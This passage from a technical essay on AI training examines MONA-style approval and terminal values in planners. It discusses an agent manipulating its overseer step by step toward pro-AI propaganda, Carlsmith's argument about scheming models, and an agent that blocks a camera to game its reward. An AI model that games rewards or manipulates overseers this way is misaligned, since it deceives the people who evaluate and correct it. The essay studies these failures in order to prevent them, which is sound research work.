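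How much this matters depends on what counts as a step. Lindner says that standard training of chatbots on human ratings is already "kind of MONA", because developers typically optimise one response at a time. For a research agent, a step might be an hour's work, and the overseer would then judge whether the approach is good instead of waiting a day for the final result.

Longer steps give the agent more room to find good solutions, but also more room for hacks within a step. Lindner advises choosing the longest step in which the agent could not cause catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible. For a very capable agent, that step may be extremely short, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate its length.

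Farquhar and colleagues argue that the trade is still worthwhile because single-step hacks are usually easier to detect. An agent with many steps can interfere with later evaluations or move into situations that people don't understand. Their argument seems plausible for the examples they studied, but they call it pragmatic and do not prove it.

### Ngo's doubt

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether training on approval is any safer than ordinary training. As Filan recounts the argument, an agent writes a book one paragraph at a time, and an overseer rates each paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. Suppose the agent is working towards pro-AI propaganda. The overseer may imagine the finished book, find it persuasive or expect it to sell well, and approve the first paragraph. The agent has gained approval for the first step of a long manipulative plan, even though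 it was trained on only one step at a time.

Lindner accepts that a policy of manipulating the overseer could be optimal under MONA, but replies that training is unlikely to find it. An agent that doesn't already plan to manipulate the overseer has to find the first step by chance, and that step will usually look odd, or at least no better than an honest one.

Filan answered with a case in which the agent can reach a long-run outcome gradually. An agent makes chemicals, and one of them happens to be slightly intoxicating. The overseer foresees feeling pleasantly woozy and giving a high rating later, takes this as a good sign, and approves now. The agent then has an incentive to make the next chemical slightly stronger. Lindner did not object to the logic, and described the case as one where the future reward leaks into the approval.

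The overseer in this story foresees the high rating but not what is wrong with it. An overseer who foresaw neither would give no extra approval, and one who foresaw both would disapprove. Lindner thinks such partial foresight is uncommon when people imagine the consequences themselves, but agrees that a prediction market could produce it. Filan thinks it could also occur in people when an agent hands work to a company or program whose methods they can't follow.

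A piece of algebra shows how much truth there is in the doubt. Let $M(s,a)$ be the total that MONA maximises, immediate reward plus approval. Now define a new reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

This equation can be rearranged into the Bellman equation, with $M$ as the optimal value of each action. If $M$ is bounded and $\gamma<1$, an agent that maximises $R$ over an unlimited horizon prefers the same actions as an agent that maximises $M$ one step at a time. An ordinary reward can encourage any behaviour that approval can, so the short horizon is not what makes the behaviour safe.

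The same formula shows that approval can remove the incentive to seek out states where the overseer is easy to fool. When the agent enters a state, the formula subtracts the best score available there, which cancels the benefit of reaching it. An ordinary reward usually has no such term. If a flaw adds 5 to the reward in a state ten steps away, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 will give up as much as 4.5 in immediate reward to get there. Under MONA, an error of 5 in the approval of a single action affects the agent's choice only when that action is available.

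This protection depends on the overseer's errors being unrelated. In Ngo's example they are related, because the overseer approves of every paragraph that leads towards the same persuasive book. The disagreement is therefore largely about how people judge actions. Approval will repeat the faults of an ordinary reward if people mostly imagine the final result and how much they would like it, but it may avoid some of those faults if they also ask how the result comes about.

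### Goals that come from somewhere else

An agent can also acquire long-run aims from sources other than its reward. Farquhar and colleagues mention that if developers give a model a "character", it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning did not encourage. Most language models also learn from large amounts of human writing before reinforcement learning begins.

MONA's approval might itself contribute to long-run aims. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argues that a model is more likely to come to want things beyond the period its training rewards if it is trained to pursue long-term goals, whether the training uses long episodes or "short episodes aimed at inducing long-term optimization". MONA fits the second description because it rewards single steps for their later usefulness. A model that wanted good long-run results could earn high approval, and so could one that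 only predicted what the overseer would say.

Christiano raised a related worry in 2014, that Arthur might predict Hugh's ratings using internal processes with goals of their own. He hoped that Hugh's approval could guide Arthur's internal decisions too, but thought this was probably the most important question to follow up.

There is limited but encouraging evidence that MONA can remove an existing tendency. Farquhar and colleagues started one Camera Dropbox experiment with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. However, blocking the camera earned less approval than doing the task properly, so training could correct it. If an agent's goal led to approved actions throughout training and to different ones only afterwards, there would be no disapproved behaviour for training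 to correct.

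## How can one find out what a terminal value is deciding, and correct it?

A designer who distrusts a planner's terminal value can replace it and see which decisions change. Five tests of this kind need little more than the planner's own scores. The table uses invented numbers to show one decision between four plans, each starting with a different action.

| Plan | Reward within the horizon | Discounted terminal value | Total | Total with one more planned step | Discounted return after the horizon |
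|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 40 | 52 | 52 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 52 | 31 |
| 3 | 9 | 44 | 53 | 53 | 34 |
| 4 | 5 | 47 | 52 | 52 | 37 |

The planner chooses plan 2, which has the highest total. The last column gives what the planner would actually earn after each plan ends. With those returns, the four plans are worth 42, 41, 43 and 42, so plan 3 is best and plan 2 is worst.

### Replace the terminal value with a constant

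If every end state has the same value, the planner compares only the rewards within the horizon and chooses plan 1. The terminal value therefore determined this decision. To find out how often that happens, the designer repeats the calculation at many recorded states and counts those where the first action changes. Later actions don't matter, because the planner replans before it reaches them.

A count near zero means the terminal value has almost no effect at those states, so improving it slightly is unlikely to help there. A high count means the terminal value changes many decisions, but not necessarily for the better. In the example, planning with the terminal value produces a plan worth 41, while planning with the constant produces one worth 42. To see which is better overall, the designer has to run the planner with each, because changing one decision affects the states where later decisions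 are made.

If some plans finish the task, their end states should keep a value of zero. The size of the constant then matters, so several sizes are worth trying.

### Split the spread of the scores

Terminal values make up 83 per cent of the average total in the table, but the choice depends on how the totals differ. Let $d_i$ be the difference between plan $i$'s total and the average total, and let $d_i^R$ and $d_i^V$ be the same differences for the reward and the terminal value. Since $d_i = d_i^R + d_i^V$,

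$$\sum_i d_i^2 = \sum_i d_i^R d_i + \sum_i d_i^V d_i.$$

Here the left side is 6 and each sum on the right is 3, so the terminal value accounts for half of the spread. The closer this share is to one, the more the plans are separated by the terminal value rather than by rewards within the horizon. The two parts can also offset each other. In the table, rewards and terminal values each vary by 7, but the totals vary by only 3, so a fairly small error can change the choice.

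In some planners, the terminal value accounts for all the differences between plans' scores. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) describes a planner that learns from recorded behaviour how to reach goals, with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal. Plans of equal length that all fall short of the goal earn the same reward, so only the learned values can make their scores differ.

### Vary the horizon

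With one more planned step, plan 2's total drops to 52 and the planner switches to plan 3. If the model and the terminal value were both exact, no total would change, because the reward for the extra step would replace the part of the terminal value that had covered it. So a change means there is an error in one of the two, but it doesn't show which. If nothing changes, there may still be an error further ahead.

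Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, varied the horizon of a planner that moved a simulated robot arm around an obstacle. The planner's terminal cost was the distance to the target. As the horizon grew from 6 steps to 15, the share of trials without a collision rose from 53 to 84 per cent. In a second version, each plan also had to end in a state from which the arm could stay safe, and the share rose only from 80 to 88 per cent. The first planner evidently needed a longer horizon to detect dangers that its terminal cost left out. Each setting had 100 trials, so the smaller rise could be due to chance.

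### Compare the predicted tail with what follows

The terminal values in the table average 44 and the later returns average 33, so the estimates are a third too high. Most of this error doesn't affect the choice of plan, because every plan is overvalued by at least 10. But plan 2 is overvalued by 14, and the extra 4 points exceed plan 3's true lead of 2, so the flip condition described earlier is met. The average error reveals little about such flips, so the designer should compare errors between candidate plans.

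Checking a terminal value is difficult on a real machine, which can follow only one plan at a time. The designer can record the estimate at each visited state and later compare it with the discounted return that followed, but this leaves out the end states that the planner rejected. A simulator that can restart from any end state can check those too, if its dynamics are accurate.

In *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation*, Alavilli, Song and colleagues (2026) found that their learned value was far too low on all kinds of terrain but correctly ranked smooth ground above rough ground. Retraining it on the returns from recorded drives brought the estimates closer to the actual returns and preserved the ranking. The size of the estimates can matter even when the ranking is right, because the planner adds them to a penalty for distance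 from the goal.

### Swap the terminal values

The last test gives each plan the terminal value of another plan, so that no plan keeps its own. This keeps the same set of numbers but breaks their connection to the end states. The example has nine such reassignments. Plan 1 wins in five, plan 2 wins in two, and the other two are ties.

The test becomes informative when repeated over many decisions. If the planner does as well with swapped values as with the original ones, the values contain no useful information about which end state is better, even if they look plausible. If it does best with the original values, worse with a constant in their place and worst with swapped values, the original values are informative and the planner uses them.

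*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* applied this idea to the predictions behind a language model's ratings. Swapping the predictions between actions reduced the share of household games that Qwen3.8-27B completed from 90.3 to 76.1 per cent, below the 81.3 per cent it completed without predictions.

### Blend estimates from every step

When longer plans do worse because the model's errors build up, the planner can rely less on the later steps. Bhardwaj and colleagues do this with the blended value described earlier, which averages over horizons. They need only one set of simulated paths to compute it. In their notation, $c_i$ is the cost of step $i$ and $\hat Q_i$ is the learned estimate of the total cost from that step onwards. One more step of the model changes the estimate by

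$$A_i = c_i + \gamma \hat Q_{i+1} - \hat Q_i,$$

and the planner minimises

$$\hat Q_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (\gamma\lambda)^i A_i.$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, just as potential-based bonuses do, and only the one at the end remains. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the planner also uses the estimates along the way and gives less weight to later steps. (This formula uses at least one step of the model even when $\lambda$ is 0, whereas the average given earlier then uses none.)

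One test of the method used a simulated pole on a cart, a 64-step plan, and a model that gave the cart and pole half their true mass. Performance was poor with $\lambda$ at 0.95 or 1 and began to decline below 0.6. Settings in between did better than a planner with the same wrong model and no learned value. The planner with $\lambda$ at 1 also had a learned value, so the improvement at lower settings came from the blending.

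Blending can't compensate for a very bad model. When the masses were too far off, learning stalled or diverged. The planner also produces the value's training targets, so the model's errors get into the value too. If the learned value is wrong in most states, a lower $\lambda$ gives its errors more influence.

### Penalise uncertain end states

The overvalued end states that a search tends to find are often unlike anything in the training data. Li and Lee (2026), in *GP–RL–MPC*, address this with a controller for a simulated chemical reactor. It estimates the terminal cost with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives a standard deviation for each estimate. The controller then uses

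$$\text{estimated cost} + \kappa \times \text{standard deviation},$$

with $\kappa$ set to 3. Suppose a familiar end state has an estimated cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has 9 and 1.5. With the penalty they cost 11.5 and 13.5, so the controller prefers the familiar one. If all end states were equally uncertain, the penalty would change nothing.

The 77 to 86 per cent reduction in tracking error cited in the opening section measures the benefit of the whole learned cost, not of the penalty alone. To study the penalty, Li and Lee also trained controllers with $\kappa$ at 0 and at −3, which favours uncertain states. They recorded each run's error in the training round just before the error first rose. On average, this was 0.19 times the error with no terminal cost when the penalty was used, 0.54 times without the penalty and 0.71 times with $\kappa$ at −3.

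Only the runs with the penalty had a rule that rejected a new controller if it did worse. This difference probably matters little here, because the measurement stops every run at its first setback. But stopping there misses later improvement. In one of the five runs without the penalty, the error score later fell to 0.39, compared with 0.47 for the corresponding run with the penalty. The penalty made progress steadier, but the experiment doesn't show that it leads to a better final controller.

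The standard deviation also covers only uncertainty about the cost in the simulator. Li and Lee point out that it does not measure how far the simulator differs from the real plant. It could therefore be small for an end state whose estimated cost is wrong for the real plant.

Another approach is to keep the search close to familiar behaviour. Hu and Xu train a policy that turns random numbers into actions resembling those in the recorded data, and their planner searches over the random numbers. On 30 sets of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, the policy reached 28.0 per cent of its goals without search. A standard search over the random numbers raised this to 40.2 per cent, but the same kind of search directly over actions lowered it to 10.0 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the first search, because both used settings chosen for another planner that searches over the random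 numbers. The drawback of this approach is that the planner will rarely find good actions unlike those in the data. Penalties on unfamiliar actions during training, as in TD-M(PC)², have a similar aim and drawback.

### Value every waypoint

A terminal value can't distinguish two routes that end in the same state, so if one of them crosses a ditch, the costs within the horizon have to account for it. Such costs are hard to write by hand for off-road driving, so Alavilli and colleagues use a learned value at every waypoint. Their planner compares 100 possible 40-metre routes, with a waypoint every 4 metres. At each waypoint, a network estimates from the terrain how well the car's driving controller would do there, taking into account progress, damage and jolts.

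The network learned from drives to a single waypoint, so each of its estimates covers a short stretch. If each estimate covered the whole remaining trip, adding them would count much of the same future ten times, and the planner could score higher by delaying, as with the repeated approval in Camera Dropbox.

In a driving simulator, a car whose planner applied a learned value at every waypoint reached its goal on 55 of 64 trips, compared with 35 for a planner that scored routes by distance and pitch. The learned value was therefore useful, but the experiment doesn't show that it has to be applied at every waypoint, since no version used it only at the end. Another version, which kept updating the value during the drive, succeeded on 52 trips according to the results table and 54 according to the text. It ran out of time on six trips, compared with two for the version that didn't update.

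The planner ignores the terrain estimates within 40 metres of the goal to make sure the car finishes. Since the goals were 70 to 170 metres from the start, those 40 metres are about a quarter to more than half of the straight-line distance. The planner also assumes a fixed speed when it evaluates the terrain, so its estimates can't reflect that a steep slope may be safe only at low speed.

### Make safety a constraint

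If a terminal value subtracts 100 for an unavoidable collision, a plan that scores 101 more within the horizon can still be chosen. A constraint rules out that plan however much it scores. Wang and colleagues use a separate *safety value*, which is the smallest margin to a violation at any later time if the arm moves to keep that margin as large as possible. They require each plan to end in a state where this value is zero or more, which means the arm can stay safe indefinitely.

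If the safety value and the model are exact and the planner starts in a safe state, it can always find another safe plan. The argument is the same as for recursive feasibility in the section on stability.

For a seven-joint arm, a neural network has to approximate the safety value, and the guarantee no longer holds. The constrained planner had 83 collisions in 500 simulated trials. Before 72 of them, it failed to find a plan that met the constraint, even though the network still rated the arm's state as safe. Requiring a larger margin can make this worse, because plans that meet it are even harder to find.

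The constraint also slowed planning to about 29 to 35 milliseconds per plan, compared with 10 to 23 without it, and the arm stayed further from its target on average. A separate filter that used the same safety value to correct the planner's actions was about as safe in simulation, with 80 to 90 per cent of trials free of collisions. On a real arm, the constrained planner was safe in eight of ten trials, the filtered one in four and the plain one in three. Ten trials are too few to settle which method is safer.

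### Score the candidates together

Language models that rate actions one at a time may apply a different standard each time, or give good and bad actions nearly the same score. *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) instead has the model rate the alternatives together. Its agent operates a computer through the screen and tries up to five actions from the same state. The model sees all the actions and the resulting screens before it scores each action from −1 to 1.

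With GPT-5-mini, the agent completed 64.3 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, a collection of everyday computer tasks. When the model scored each action separately and everything else stayed the same, the agent completed 58.0 per cent, or about 23 fewer tasks.

Joint scoring makes scores comparable only within one group of alternatives. The agent's tree search also compares scores across groups, so inconsistent scoring between groups can still mislead it. The search is also slow. Successful tasks took 1,116 seconds on average, compared with 313 for Agent S3, which makes several independent attempts and picks one. Most of the extra time probably comes from exploring more actions rather than from joint scoring, which can replace several separate ratings with one.

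Comparing actions side by side also doesn't supply facts that the model lacks. In the placebo-controlled study, a model's own predictions didn't improve single decisions even when it was shown all four actions at once.

### When the value is right about the wrong objective

In Camera Dropbox, the one-step planner blocks the camera when its terminal value is $V^*$ for the measured reward, but not when it is zero, so the constant test correctly identifies the terminal value as the reason for the hack. But the other tests reveal no error. The planner goes on to earn exactly the predicted tail of 1.81, and a longer horizon leads to the same decision.

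The remedies don't help either. Estimates from every step agree, so blending them changes nothing. If the planner has practised the hack often, the hack's value is no longer uncertain, so the uncertainty penalty is almost zero. Learned values at every waypoint would also favour the hack if they came from the same reward, and so would a language model that compared actions by the measured reward they lead to. A constraint could prevent the hack, but only if the designer had thought to forbid blocking the camera. To correct this planner, the designer has to change what the terminal value predicts.
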